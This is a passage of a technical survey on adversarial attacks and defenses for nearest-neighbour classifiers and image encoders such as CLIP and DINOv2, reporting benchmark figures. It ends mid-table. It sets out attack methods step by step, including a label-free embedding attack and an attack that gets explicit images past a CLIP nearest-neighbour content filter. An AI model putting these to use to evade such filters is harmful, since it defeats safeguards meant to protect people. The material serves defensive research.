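
The obvious way to help a neighbour search would be to minimise entanglement. Frosst and colleagues maximised it instead, in every layer before the output:

cross-entropy + α · (sum of the hidden layers' entanglement), with α < 0

Cross-entropy is the ordinary classification loss, and it still forces the output layer to separate the classes.

One reason for this choice was that, as an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, entanglement in its last block of layers dropped at first and then rose in every layer except the final one. Frosst and colleagues took this as a sign that the earlier layers learn features that several classes share. They also argue that grouping images strictly by class is risky, because if every region of feature space belongs to some class, an attacked or unfamiliar image can land among examples that all have the same wrong label. If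 the groups reflect other similarities and contain several classes, such an image should have fewer neighbours from the predicted class than an ordinary image does, and the DkNN would give it low credibility.

The extra term made the networks slightly more accurate. Average accuracy rose from 98.82 to 99.16 per cent on MNIST and from 90.25 to 91.06 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, over four runs each, and from 89.71 to 89.90 per cent on CIFAR-10, over 100 runs. On SVHN, the best run improved from 87.63 to 88.81 per cent. An automatic search on CIFAR-10 could give α either sign and settled on large negative values, which is independent support for mixing the classes. The term seems to limit overfitting, as a regulariser does. On SVHN, the entangled network began to overfit about 5,000 training steps later than the ordinary one.

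Frosst and colleagues tested the DkNN's credibility on ordinary and entangled networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. They attacked the networks with FGSM and BIM at budgets from 0.01 to 0.5 and plotted the DkNN's average credibility against its accuracy at each budget. Credibility followed accuracy more closely for the entangled networks. This also held for BIM images built on a different network, so the result probably does not come from gradients that fail to guide the attack. Maximising the triplet loss, a related measure that compares an image with one from its own class and one from another, seemed to have the opposite effect on MNIST.

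Attacks also transferred less well between networks. BIM images built on an entangled network were noticeably less effective against an ordinary one, and entangled networks were less vulnerable to images built on other networks. Frosst and colleagues suggest this is because the gradients of separately trained entangled networks do not align the way those of ordinary networks do. The benefit disappears if the attacker has access to the network and can follow its gradients.

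Frosst and colleagues say they do not claim robustness to adversarial examples. Their plots show averages over sets of attacked images, whereas a detector has to tell individual attacked images from clean ones at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Their attacks also targeted the network's output, so the experiments did not test whether an attacker could give an image high credibility by pulling it towards stored examples of one class.

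They did consider whether mixing the classes makes a network easier to attack, since it brings images of different classes closer together. As evidence that it need not, they measured entanglement in an adversarially trained MNIST network. Entanglement was higher than in an ordinary network in the two convolutional layers (2.21 compared with 1.39, and 1.97 compared with 0.75) but much lower in the next layer (0.46 compared with 1.75).

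A simpler explanation for the convolutional layers' figures may be that adversarial training raised the measured entanglement just by shrinking the distances between features. Frosst and colleagues measured entanglement at a fixed temperature of 100, so the result depends on the scale of the features. If all the distances in a batch of 128 digits were much smaller than 10, every weight would be close to 1 and the loss would be about 2.4, however the classes were arranged.

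### Well-separated classes can be easier to attack

Sitawarin and Wagner tested the loss differently in June 2019, in the paper that also proposed their certified classifier. They trained the small network from the original DkNN tests on MNIST with seven objectives. They classified each digit by the vote of its 75 nearest neighbours, using features from the third convolutional layer. Their attack pulled the digit's representation towards a group of stored examples from another class and looked for the smallest l2 change that altered the vote.

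Two of the networks used mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. Manifold mixup also averages representations inside the network. Three networks learned without labels. One was an autoencoder, another was a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution, and the third predicted how far an image had been rotated.

| Features | Accuracy on clean digits | Average l2 change needed | Accuracy at l2 2.0 |
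|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 94.57% | 3.14 | 76.8% |
| Ordinary training | 98.70% | 2.11 | 50.1% |
| Soft nearest-neighbour loss, minimised | 99.40% | 1.71 | 26.6% |
| Input mixup | 98.12% | 2.07 | 50.1% |
| Manifold mixup | 98.38% | 2.23 | 52.7% |
| Autoencoder | 95.09% | 3.07 | 74.5% |
| Variational autoencoder | 96.80% | 2.09 | 48.8% |
| Rotation prediction | 91.29% | 2.22 | 48.3% |

Minimising the soft nearest-neighbour loss gave features that were the most accurate but the least robust. When the network classified inputs without a neighbour search, it was also easier to fool than an ordinarily trained network. The CW attack needed an average change of 1.25, compared with 1.47 for ordinary training.

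Sitawarin and Wagner offer two measurements as an explanation. One is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which tends to be lower when representations cluster. The other is the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny pixel change between the input and the layer. Minimising the soft nearest-neighbour loss lowered LID from 8.51 to 7.00 but raised the spectral norm from 26.2 to 37.8, so the training packed each class more tightly but also made the features more sensitive to pixel changes. At a spectral norm of 37.8, a pixel change of l2 size 0.01 can move the representation by up to about 0.38.

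The autoencoder had a stretching factor of only 1.47 and a LID of 14.48, close to the raw-pixel values of 1 and 12.87. Its accuracy and robustness were also close to those of a pixel search, so it may have been robust mainly because its features preserved distances between images. Preserving these distances would not help much with photographs. Sitawarin and Wagner tried features learned without labels on CIFAR-10, but a neighbour search on most of them was too inaccurate to be worth testing.

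The stretching factor is only a rough guide to robustness. Doubling every feature would double the factor without changing any image's neighbours, so it means little unless the distance between classes is also known. The variational autoencoder had a factor of only 2.12 but was no more robust than the ordinary network. Sitawarin and Wagner regard the two measurements as a sanity check rather than an accurate measure of robustness.

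Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning* that a wide margin between classes in feature space does not guarantee robustness, because a small change to the input may still cross it. *CÆNL* (2026) reports that training improved its image classifiers' clean accuracy and the arrangement of classes in their features, but across its main classification experiments the final networks labelled at most one of 5,000 attacked images correctly. That test used the networks' own outputs rather than a neighbour search.

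The results of Sitawarin and Wagner are compatible with those of Frosst and colleagues because the two groups pushed the loss in opposite directions. Frosst and colleagues used a negative α, which mixes the classes, and measured how well credibility followed accuracy. Sitawarin and Wagner measured how large a change the attacker needed. They also tried negative values of α but report results only for α = 1, which separates the classes and which they describe as the best setting. Mixing the classes therefore seems not to have helped in their test.

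### Neighbour search on adversarially trained features

Adversarial training directly reduces a network's sensitivity to changes in the pixels. In Sitawarin and Wagner's MNIST network, adversarial training with l2 perturbations made the features less sensitive (the stretching factor fell from 26.2 to 1.76) and more tightly clustered (LID fell from 8.51 to 6.47).

The next table compares networks with and without a neighbour search. The attack on the networks alone was CW, and the attack on the neighbour search was the one described above.

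| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy, network alone | Clean accuracy, neighbour search | Average l2 change, network alone | Average l2 change, neighbour search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.78% | 98.70% | 1.47 | 2.11 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 94.70% | 97.26% | 2.91 | 3.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.99% | 93.01% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.45% | 79.45% | 1.24 | 2.30 |

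On MNIST, the neighbour search recovered much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training and seemed to make the network slightly harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, it nearly doubled the change an attacker needed, from 1.24 to 2.30, when the features were adversarially trained, but it made the classifier easier to fool with ordinary features.

Adversarial training also helped features learned without labels. For rotation prediction on MNIST, it raised the accuracy of the neighbour search from 91.29 to 97.16 per cent and the average change needed to fool it from 2.22 to 3.00. The original rotation network identified the rotation of 99.29 per cent of digits, although a 1 or an 8 looks much the same upside down. Sitawarin and Wagner suspect that the network relied on subtle clues that an attacker could easily alter, and that adversarial training made it use more stable features, which digits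 of the same class are more likely to share.

Their attack struggled to find adversarial examples for an MNIST network trained against l-infinity changes, which at first made that network look very robust. But the boundary attack then found adversarial changes averaging about 2.0 in size on the first 100 digits. On the network trained against l2 changes, the two attacks found changes of similar size.

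A stronger attack that Sitawarin and Wagner published in 2020 reversed the result on MNIST. It needed changes of at most 2.46 to fool the classifiers with a neighbour search, compared with 2.83 for the adversarially trained network alone. The advantage reported for neighbour search in 2019 had therefore come at least partly from testing with a weak attack.

The 2020 tests did not include CIFAR-10, so the evidence for the improvement from 1.24 to 2.30 still comes from the older attack. For a search on one late layer of the adversarially trained MNIST network, the newer attack cut the change needed by 22 per cent. The same reduction on CIFAR-10 would lower 2.30 to about 1.8, still above 1.24. But the reduction could differ on a deeper network and harder images, so the size of the advantage on CIFAR-10 is uncertain.

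### Storing attacked images as well as clean ones

In 2021, Wang and colleagues proposed DAEkNN to remedy the DkNN's collapse on CIFAR-10. It starts from an adversarially trained network and adds a second collection of images, which the defender makes by attacking the training images with PGD. For each new image, the classifier finds neighbours in both collections and combines their votes.

The collection with the closer neighbours has more influence. If d_c is the distance to the clean neighbours and d_a the distance to the attacked ones, the votes of the attacked neighbours have weight

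exp(d_c) / (exp(d_c) + exp(d_a))

and the votes of the clean neighbours have the rest. For distances of 2 and 1, the attacked neighbours have a weight of 0.73. Wang and colleagues reason that an attacked image no longer resembles clean images of its class very closely, so attacked images of that class may be better examples to compare it with.

Tests of each part of the method used VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with nearest-neighbour search in the third and fourth blocks of layers. The attack was ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

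| Classifier | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.24% | 0.06% |
| DkNN on the ordinary network | 91.78% | 0.06% |
| The same, with stored attacked images | 85.96% | 13.10% |
| Adversarially trained network | 85.56% | 31.62% |
| DkNN on an adversarially trained network | 79.90% | 46.66% |
| DAEkNN | 78.44% | 50.48% |

Most of the improvement came from adversarial training, which raised the DkNN's accuracy on attacked images from 0.06 to 46.66 per cent. Storing attacked images added less than 4 points to that. On clean images, DAEkNN was about 13 points less accurate than the original DkNN and 7 points less accurate than the adversarially trained network alone. On MNIST, under attacks of size 80/255, it classified 68.26 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 62.28 per cent for the adversarially trained network.

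The only attack in these tests was PGD on the network's classification loss, which ignores the neighbour search. A fair comparison with the adversarially trained network would also need an attack on the neighbours. The later ASK attack, which targets the neighbours, reduced a DkNN on a similar VGG16 network, with the same training budget and the same two blocks, to 41.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 46.66 per cent here. These tests probably overestimate DAEkNN's robustness too. An informed attacker could use both collections as guide samples, and the stored attacked images may lie closer to the class boundaries, where they would be easier to reach.

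### Training against attacks on the neighbours

The ASK attack changes an image's neighbours by raising a smooth loss based on its similarity to stored examples of each class. Wang and colleagues also used that loss for training, in a method they call ASK-Defense. At each training step, the defender makes two attacked versions of every image. The first, x′₁, raises the ordinary classification loss, as in adversarial training. The second, x′₂, raises the ASK loss at a chosen layer. The network then learns to reduce both:

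L_CE(x′₁, y) + λ · L_ASK(x′₂)

With λ = 0 this is adversarial training, and the experiments used λ = 1. To save time, the defender compares x′₂ with a sample of images from each class rather than searching the whole training set for its neighbours.

To score a class, the attack averages the input's similarities to that class's images and then takes the exponential, while the defense takes the exponential of each similarity and adds them up. Suppose two images of a class have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the input, and the temperature is 0.1. The attack's formula gives e⁷, or about 1,100, and both images affect it equally. The defense's formula gives e⁹ + e⁵, or about 8,250, and the closer image supplies 98 per cent of that. A single close example can therefore give a class a high score, so training does not have to pull all of a class's images together. This makes the defense's loss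 very similar to the soft nearest-neighbour loss. Both are low when the anchor has close neighbours of its own class, but in ASK-Defense the anchor is an attacked image.

Wang and colleagues compared ASK-Defense with adversarial training alone and with adversarial training plus the soft nearest-neighbour loss. They added each neighbour loss only to the fourth block of layers. Protecting the fourth block also made the third more robust, but protecting the third did not help the fourth. The table gives the DkNN's accuracy under the ASK attack at 8/255, with five neighbours per layer.

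| Dataset | Blocks searched | Adversarial training | With soft nearest-neighbour loss | ASK-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Third | 35.1% | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fourth | 36.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 41.0% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| Imagenette | Third | 34.4% | 32.1% | 37.9% |
| Imagenette | Fourth | 26.7% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Imagenette | Both | 34.5% | 34.1% | 35.8% |

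ASK-Defense did best in every row, beating adversarial training by up to 7.6 points. That lead was smaller when the DkNN searched both blocks, at 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on Imagenette. The lead over the soft nearest-neighbour loss was also small in some rows, such as the fourth block on Imagenette.

Because the network had trained against the same kind of attack used to test it, Wang and colleagues also ran AdvKNN and Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack on CIFAR-10. ASK-Defense did best against both, with 56.45 and 72.0 per cent accuracy when the DkNN searched both blocks, compared with 54.1 and 54.85 for adversarial training. The gain is therefore not specific to one attack. All these scores are higher than those under the ASK attack, so they do not lower the estimate of robust accuracy. Running the ASK attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy on the fourth block only from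 43.6 to 42.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not test the defense with Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack.

They also combined their loss with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that trains the network to classify an input the same way before and after an attack. At 8/255, this raised the DkNN's accuracy from 33.08 to 40.05 per cent when it used both blocks, but only from 37.56 to 38.3 per cent when it used the third block alone.

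The baselines in these comparisons were weak. The CIFAR-10 network had been trained against changes of 4/255 and the Imagenette network against changes of 2/255, but the tests used 8/255. Under PGD at that budget, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 31.65 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.28 per cent for the best network on RobustBench. The extra loss may improve a stronger network less.

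### Pulling attacked images back to their class

Metric learning trains a network so that distances in feature space reflect similarity, usually by pulling images of the same class together and pushing other classes away. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, added a term of this kind to adversarial training, using the triplet loss. The anchor a′ is an attacked image, p is a clean image of its true class, and n is a clean image of another class. With D as the distance between representations and m as a margin, the loss is

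max{ D(a′, p) − D(a′, n) + m, 0 }

The choice of n affects how much the network learns from each triplet. Suppose m is 0.2 and an attacked cat is 0.4 from a clean cat, 0.3 from the nearest dog and 0.9 from a randomly chosen dog. With the nearest dog the loss is 0.3, so training moves the attacked cat away from it. With the random dog the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the triplet. Mao and colleagues therefore choose the nearest wrong-class image in a batch. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD with 20 restarts, the network reached 50.03 per cent accuracy with this choice, compared with 45.55 for random choices and 45.21 for adversarial training alone.

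They also classified attacked images by the vote of 50 neighbours. Compared with adversarial training, the triplet loss raised accuracy from 93.01 to 96.98 per cent on MNIST and from 47.46 to 51.74 per cent on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy rose only slightly, from 20.20 to 20.72 per cent. The attack was again PGD on the network's own output, so these figures do not show how well the neighbour vote would resist an attack aimed at it.

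Mao and colleagues also measured how far misclassified attacked images lie from the wrong class, which matters for detectors. They divided the average distance between these images and clean members of that class by the average distance among the clean members. A ratio of 1 means that the attacked images lie no further from the class than its own members do. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the triplet loss raised the ratio from 1.31 to 1.85, so successful attacks stood out more. At 8/255, the ratio rose only from 1.05 to 1.09 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet. On those two datasets, a detector that checks distances to neighbours would struggle to tell attacked images from clean ones, even before an attacker tried to evade it.

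Other researchers have trained networks for image retrieval, where the output is a ranked list of similar images rather than a label. They often measure success by Recall@1, the share of queries whose nearest neighbour has the right class. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) applied adversarial training to such networks. On a large collection of product photographs, five steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.01 reduced an ordinarily trained network's Recall@1 to 0.2 per cent, while an adversarially trained network scored 53.6 per cent under the same attack. Because a retrieval network has no class output to attack, this is better evidence about the neighbours than results from PGD on a classifier. But five steps is a short attack, and the budget is less than a third of the usual one for CIFAR-10.

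Adversarial examples can also improve retrieval of clean images. *Advancing Deep Metric Learning Through Multiple Batch Norms And Multi-Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2022) trained models on images altered to resemble several classes at once, as well as images altered to resemble one. It reports that Recall@1 on clean images rose by up to 2.95 per cent and that robustness to altered inputs improved 2.12-fold.

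A more direct approach is to train the distance metric so that the neighbour vote is robust. During training, Yang and colleagues penalise examples that lie close to their nearest adversarial example, and they report a larger certified region around each input. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) notes that the standard measures of a kNN classifier's robustness are hard to train on because they have no gradient, so its method, ARML, uses one that has a gradient.

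### Whether the vote adds anything to robust features

It is unclear how much a neighbour search adds to a network's own output once the network has robust features. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* found little difference between the network's output and a neighbour vote at the second-to-last layer. Its training method separates features that stay the same under attack from those an attack can alter, and classifies images with the stable ones. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the neighbour vote had 58.1 per cent accuracy and the network's output had 58.0. The figures were 55.1 and 55.0 per cent on SVHN, but on Tiny ImageNet the vote did worse, at 22.6 per cent compared with 24.6.

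The paper's nearest-neighbour results for adversarial training and the triplet loss on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet match those of Mao and colleagues after rounding, so they are probably not a separate measurement. They still show the same pattern. With the triplet loss on CIFAR-10, the neighbour vote was 51.7 per cent accurate and the network's output was 51.6 per cent accurate.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) compared a network's final linear layer with a neighbour vote on the features that layer receives. The two usually gave the same label, even when it was wrong. This suggests that the attack has already moved the image into another class's region of feature space by that stage, so replacing the last layer with a neighbour search rarely helps.

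Searching earlier layers can still help. In Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a neighbour search of the fourth block was about 5 points more accurate under the ASK attack than the network's output under PGD. ASK-Defense narrowed the difference to about 3 points, with 43.6 per cent for the neighbour search and 40.36 per cent for the output. On Imagenette, the difference fell from about 7 points to less than 1. The training improved the network's output more than the neighbour vote, so a defender could get most of the benefit without storing any examples.

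## Nearest neighbours in the features of large pretrained encoders

Nearly all the neighbour searches described so far used features from networks trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets. Newer encoders, networks that output a vector (called an embedding) instead of a label, are trained on a hundred to a thousand times as many images. Searches using their embeddings return much better neighbours for clean photographs, but measurements from 2025 show that the extra data does not make those neighbours hard for an attacker to change. Resistance to attack still depends mostly on adversarial training.

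### How CLIP and DINOv2 learn

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that share one feature space. Training pulls each image's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image without further training, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's.

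DINOv2, from Meta, learns without captions or labels. A teacher network and a student network receive different views of the same image, and training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output. The student also learns to predict the features of hidden parts of the image. The training set has 142 million images, about 110 times as many as ImageNet.

Researchers often test a large pretrained encoder by freezing its weights and running kNN on the embeddings. The kNN vote has no parameters to train, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on the features, whereas a trained output layer could compensate for some of their faults. Many companies build image search on public encoders, which attackers can also download.

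### Moving an embedding without labels or stored images

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, describe an attack that needs only the encoder f.

1. The attacker averages the embeddings of some ordinary images to get a mean, μ.
2. The attacker computes z₀ = f(x) − μ for the original image x. Subtracting the mean matters because some encoders place all their embeddings on one side of the origin, where any two images look similar by cosine.
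3. In small steps within the budget, the attacker changes the image to lower the cosine similarity between f(x′) − μ and z₀.

The similarity is highest at the original image, so its gradient there is zero. An implementation should therefore start from a slightly noisy copy, as a similar attack in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) does.

The attack disrupts any neighbour search built on the encoder, whatever the database or k, because the search uses only the embedding. If the attack turns the embedding by 90 degrees, a stored image that was 20 degrees away is now at least 70 degrees away, and any stored image closer than that ranks ahead of it.

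This label-free attack pushes the input's embedding away from its original position, which anyone with the encoder can compute. Unlike PGD-FS, the attack on the web-scale database, it does not depend on the defender's photographs, so keeping them secret does not stop it. Because it doesn't control where the embedding ends up, it suits someone who wants to avoid a match, for example with a copyrighted photograph, better than someone who wants a particular label.

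### Retrieval with ordinary encoders

Pulfer and colleagues tested the attack on a collection of photographs of Oxford landmarks, where the task is to find other pictures of the landmark in the query. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP). For each query, it is calculated by taking the share of correct results up to each rank where a correct image appears, and averaging these shares. Correct images at ranks 1 and 3 give (1 + 2/3)/2, or 83 per cent. The attack changed the pixels by a root-mean-square of about 1 per cent of their range, or 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels. The table gives the mAP for queries of medium difficulty.

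| DINOv2 model | Parameters | Clean queries | Attacked queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 67.3% | 1.1% |
| Base | 85 million | 71.7% | 2.0% |
| Large | 303 million | 74.4% | 1.9% |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 72.9% | 7.5% |

Even with a 50-fold increase in size, DINOv2 scored below 8 per cent under attack. These tests predate its successor, DINOv3, which Meta released later in 2025, but the trend does not suggest that size alone would solve the problem. CLIP did no better, as the attack cut its accuracy from 55.95 to 0.03 per cent when it classified ImageNet-style photographs by matching them to captions.

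Hiding a modified encoder gave more protection. Pulfer and colleagues built attacks on the public DINOv2 and tested them on classifiers that used fine-tuned versions of it. Accuracy under attack was 0.2 per cent with the public encoder and 10.4 per cent after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a few small added matrices. Fine-tuning all the weights raised it to 92.4 per cent. These classifiers used trained output layers rather than neighbour search, but neighbour search should also benefit if the attack doesn't move the new encoder's embeddings. The protection lasts only while the attacker has no copy of the fine-tuned encoder.

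Training without labels gives little robustness by itself. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one, all based on ResNet-50 and trained on ImageNet. With an output layer trained on frozen features, average ImageNet accuracy across their attacks was 34.5 per cent for the supervised network and between 32.1 and 40.5 per cent for the others. Three of the seven scored below the supervised network, although Çağatan et al. conclude that self-supervised models are consistently more robust. The averages also include universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image and did less damage than changes made for each image separately.

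*Self-supervised Adversarial Training* (2019) had already proposed kNN on frozen self-supervised features as a defense. *THAT* (2021) tested a neighbour search on ImageNet using features from contrastive training, which teaches an encoder to give related images similar features and other images different ones. Under ten steps of PGD, the search had 15 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.66 per cent for an ordinary softmax classifier. With adversarially trained features, the search's accuracy rose to 35.4 per cent.

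### Adversarial fine-tuning of an encoder

Adversarial training from scratch would be very expensive at this scale, so researchers fine-tune an existing encoder on attacked images. Two widely used methods differ in what the attacked embedding should match. TeCoA matches it to the caption of the right class. With φ as the image encoder, ψ as the text encoder and t_k as the caption for class k, TeCoA minimises

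max over allowed δ of −log [ exp(cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t_y))) / Σ_k exp(cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t_k))) ]

where y is the true class. FARE needs no labels or captions. It keeps the attacked embedding close to the embedding that the original encoder, φ₀, gives the clean image:

max over allowed δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

The maximisation in FARE is almost the same as the label-free attack, so FARE trains the encoder directly against it.

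Croce and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with both methods for two passes through ImageNet, at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The table shows how accurately a convolutional version of CLIP classifies images by caption.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 71.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
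| FARE | 62.6% | 42.3% | 23.4% | 60.2% | 44.1% | 28.4% |
| TeCoA | 67.1% | 51.7% | 35.3% | 56.2% | 44.1% | 31.8% |

TeCoA did better on ImageNet, whose labels it had used, while FARE kept more clean accuracy on the other datasets. Both scored lower than the ImageNet classifiers on RobustBench, which average 46.69 per cent at 4/255.

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that FARE's clean accuracy dropped sharply and fluctuated early in training at budgets of 8/255 and above. Their method keeps FARE's objective but limits how far clean embeddings may move:

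‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖φ₀(x)‖²

During training, a small second network assigns each image a penalty weight, which grows when the image breaks the limit. Khodabandeh and colleagues report higher robust accuracy than FARE with a fixed penalty, at similar clean accuracy. They also prove that, while the limit holds, an embedding's cosine similarity to any vector changes by at most 2√ρ. For ρ = 0.1, this bound is 0.63. The true maximum is about 0.32, because the embedding can turn by at most 18 degrees under the limit. Either figure may exceed the difference in similarity between close neighbours, so the limit does not guarantee that a clean image keeps the same neighbours.

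### Neighbours found by robust encoders

Croce and colleagues also ran the label-free attack on image retrieval, with a budget of 4/255 and 100 steps. The table gives the mAP for medium-difficulty queries on the Oxford landmarks and a similar Paris collection. DreamSim is a similarity measure that combines three encoders and is trained on human judgements.

| Encoder or metric | Oxford, clean | Oxford, attacked | Paris, clean | Paris, attacked |
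|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.7% | 0.9% | 74.6% | 2.4% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 34.1% | 32.1% | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| CLIP with FARE | 42.2% | 33.4% | 64.1% | 58.6% |
| DINO | 36.6% | 1.0% | 63.5% | 4.8% |
| DINO with FARE | 33.0% | 30.6% | 57.5% | 54.0% |
| DreamSim | 44.5% | 0.8% | 69.4% | 3.2% |
| LipSim | 14.7% | 6.4% | 30.6% | 19.2% |

Under attack, CLIP with FARE kept about four-fifths of its clean score on Oxford and nine-tenths on Paris, while ordinary encoders lost almost all of theirs. On clean queries, FARE lowered the score slightly on Oxford but by more than 10 points on Paris. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) argues that an encoder less sensitive to pixel changes is also less expressive, and advises against relying on adversarial fine-tuning alone.

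For everyday scenes, the evidence is only qualitative. Croce and colleagues show the nearest neighbours of sample COCO photographs among 15,000 others, before and after an attack at 4/255. After the attack, CLIP with FARE usually still found a photograph with similar content, but DreamSim and LipSim often did not.

Fine-tuning also brought distances closer to human judgement. In one test, people had chosen which of two images looked more like a third. CLIP's distances matched their choices 87.2 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 90.6 per cent after FARE and 92.3 per cent after TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, the match rate fell to zero for the original CLIP, 74.3 per cent for FARE and 81.9 per cent for TeCoA. Running the attack on the FARE version for 1,000 steps instead of 100 did not lower the rate further, and neither did adding the Square attack.

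A content filter faces a different attacker, who wants a specific wrong label. Croce and colleagues built a filter that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 stored pictures, 500 each of safe, sexually explicit and intermediate content. The attacker knew the encoder but not the stored pictures, and moved an explicit image's embedding towards the embeddings of 16 safe images from outside the stored set. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the share of explicit images that the filter labelled correctly fell from 91.6 to 4.2 per cent with ordinary CLIP, and from 92.2 to 75.0 per cent with FARE. In a similar test on ImageNet photographs of guns, the share labelled correctly fell from 99.1 to 9.9 per cent with CLIP, and from 98.0 to 92.4 per cent with FARE.

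Sixteen substitute images were enough against ordinary CLIP. The database was far smaller than that of Dubey and colleagues, so the result does not directly test a billion-image defense, but it weakens their case for relying on secrecy.

The figures for FARE are upper limits, because an attacker who had the stored pictures could aim for the safe one closest to the input. Matching that one picture would be enough, since the filter uses a single neighbour. It was also easier to make the filter block safe images than to make it accept unsafe ones. With FARE, it labelled 88.6 per cent of safe images correctly before an attack and 50.6 per cent after one. All these comparisons change the encoder and keep the neighbour search the same, so they measure the value of robust features rather than of the search.

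### Comparing images with captions instead of stored images

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents A4D, a three-step detector that uses the sensitivity of ordinary CLIP to flag adversarial inputs.

1. The defender embeds ten captions that describe image damage, such as "An image with corrupted pixels".
2. For 200 clean images, the defender computes the cosine similarity to each caption and rescales each caption's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Principal component analysis then finds v, the direction in which the ten values vary most.
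3. For a new image, the defender computes the ten rescaled similarities, u, and uses u · v as the score. A high score suggests an attack.

For two captions, with u = (1.5, 0.5) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the score would be 1.5. Unlike a search of stored images, A4D measures how closely the image matches descriptions of damage and ignores the predicted class. The 200 clean images only set the scale and the direction v, so the defender needs neither a large database nor access to the classifier.

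Krakover and colleagues tested seven attacks on four classifiers. The table gives the AUC for four of the attacks on Tiny ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255 for PGD and AutoAttack.

| Classifier under attack | PGD | AutoAttack | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.863 | 0.856 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.773 | 0.786 |
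| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.628 | 0.635 |

They attribute the weaker results to differences in how the attacks change an image. PGD and AutoAttack add something like random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to, while CW and DeepFool change pixels mostly along the edges of objects. A detector that responds to noise may also flag grainy but harmless photographs.

The detector depends on attacks more than the term "zero-shot" suggests. Krakover and colleagues picked the captions by their performance on a validation set, and found that the obvious choice, "A noisy image", barely separated clean images from attacked ones. They also used attacked images to choose the rule for combining the similarities. For DeiT-Small, the rule's validation figures are identical to the final results, so they seem to have chosen and tested it on the same images.

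Every attack targeted the classifier, and none tried to evade CLIP. An attacker who knew about the detector would find it easier to evade than a neighbour vote, because its score changes smoothly with the pixels and the gradient is simple to compute. Such an attacker could probably lower the score while still fooling the classifier, since the label-free attack can move CLIP's embeddings almost arbitrarily.

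### Defenses that act when an image arrives

Several recent defenses for CLIP also act at test time but use no stored images. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* alters the input again, so that its embedding moves away from where the attacker put it. *ATAC* (2025) instead corrects the embedding using altered copies of the input, on the grounds that moving it away from the attacker's position may not restore the right meaning. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a strong response there, then moves suspicious inputs back towards clean features.

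In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) search stored images to find manufacturing defects rather than to recognise objects. DINOv2 divides each photograph into 1,024 patches and outputs a vector for each patch. The database holds the patch vectors from one to eight photographs of defect-free products. The system measures the distance from each new patch vector to its nearest stored vector, then averages the largest 1 per cent of these distances. A high average indicates a defect.

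To attack the search, Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict a patch's distance to its nearest stored neighbour, then followed that network's gradient. AdvKNN imitates a neighbour vote in much the same way. Their defense shifts the input by a few pixels in eight ways and takes the median result, because the attacker's changes depend on where the patch boundaries fall. It also uses a second small network, trained on clean and altered versions of the stored photographs, to move each patch's features back towards clean ones before the search.

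The table gives the AUC for telling defective products from sound ones, with four stored photographs and an attack budget of 8/255. The defense-aware attack backpropagates through the correcting network and averages its gradient over ten random shifts.

| Dataset | Clean, no defense | Attacked, no defense | Defense under ordinary attack | Defense under defense-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
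| MVTec-AD | 0.975 | 0.258 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
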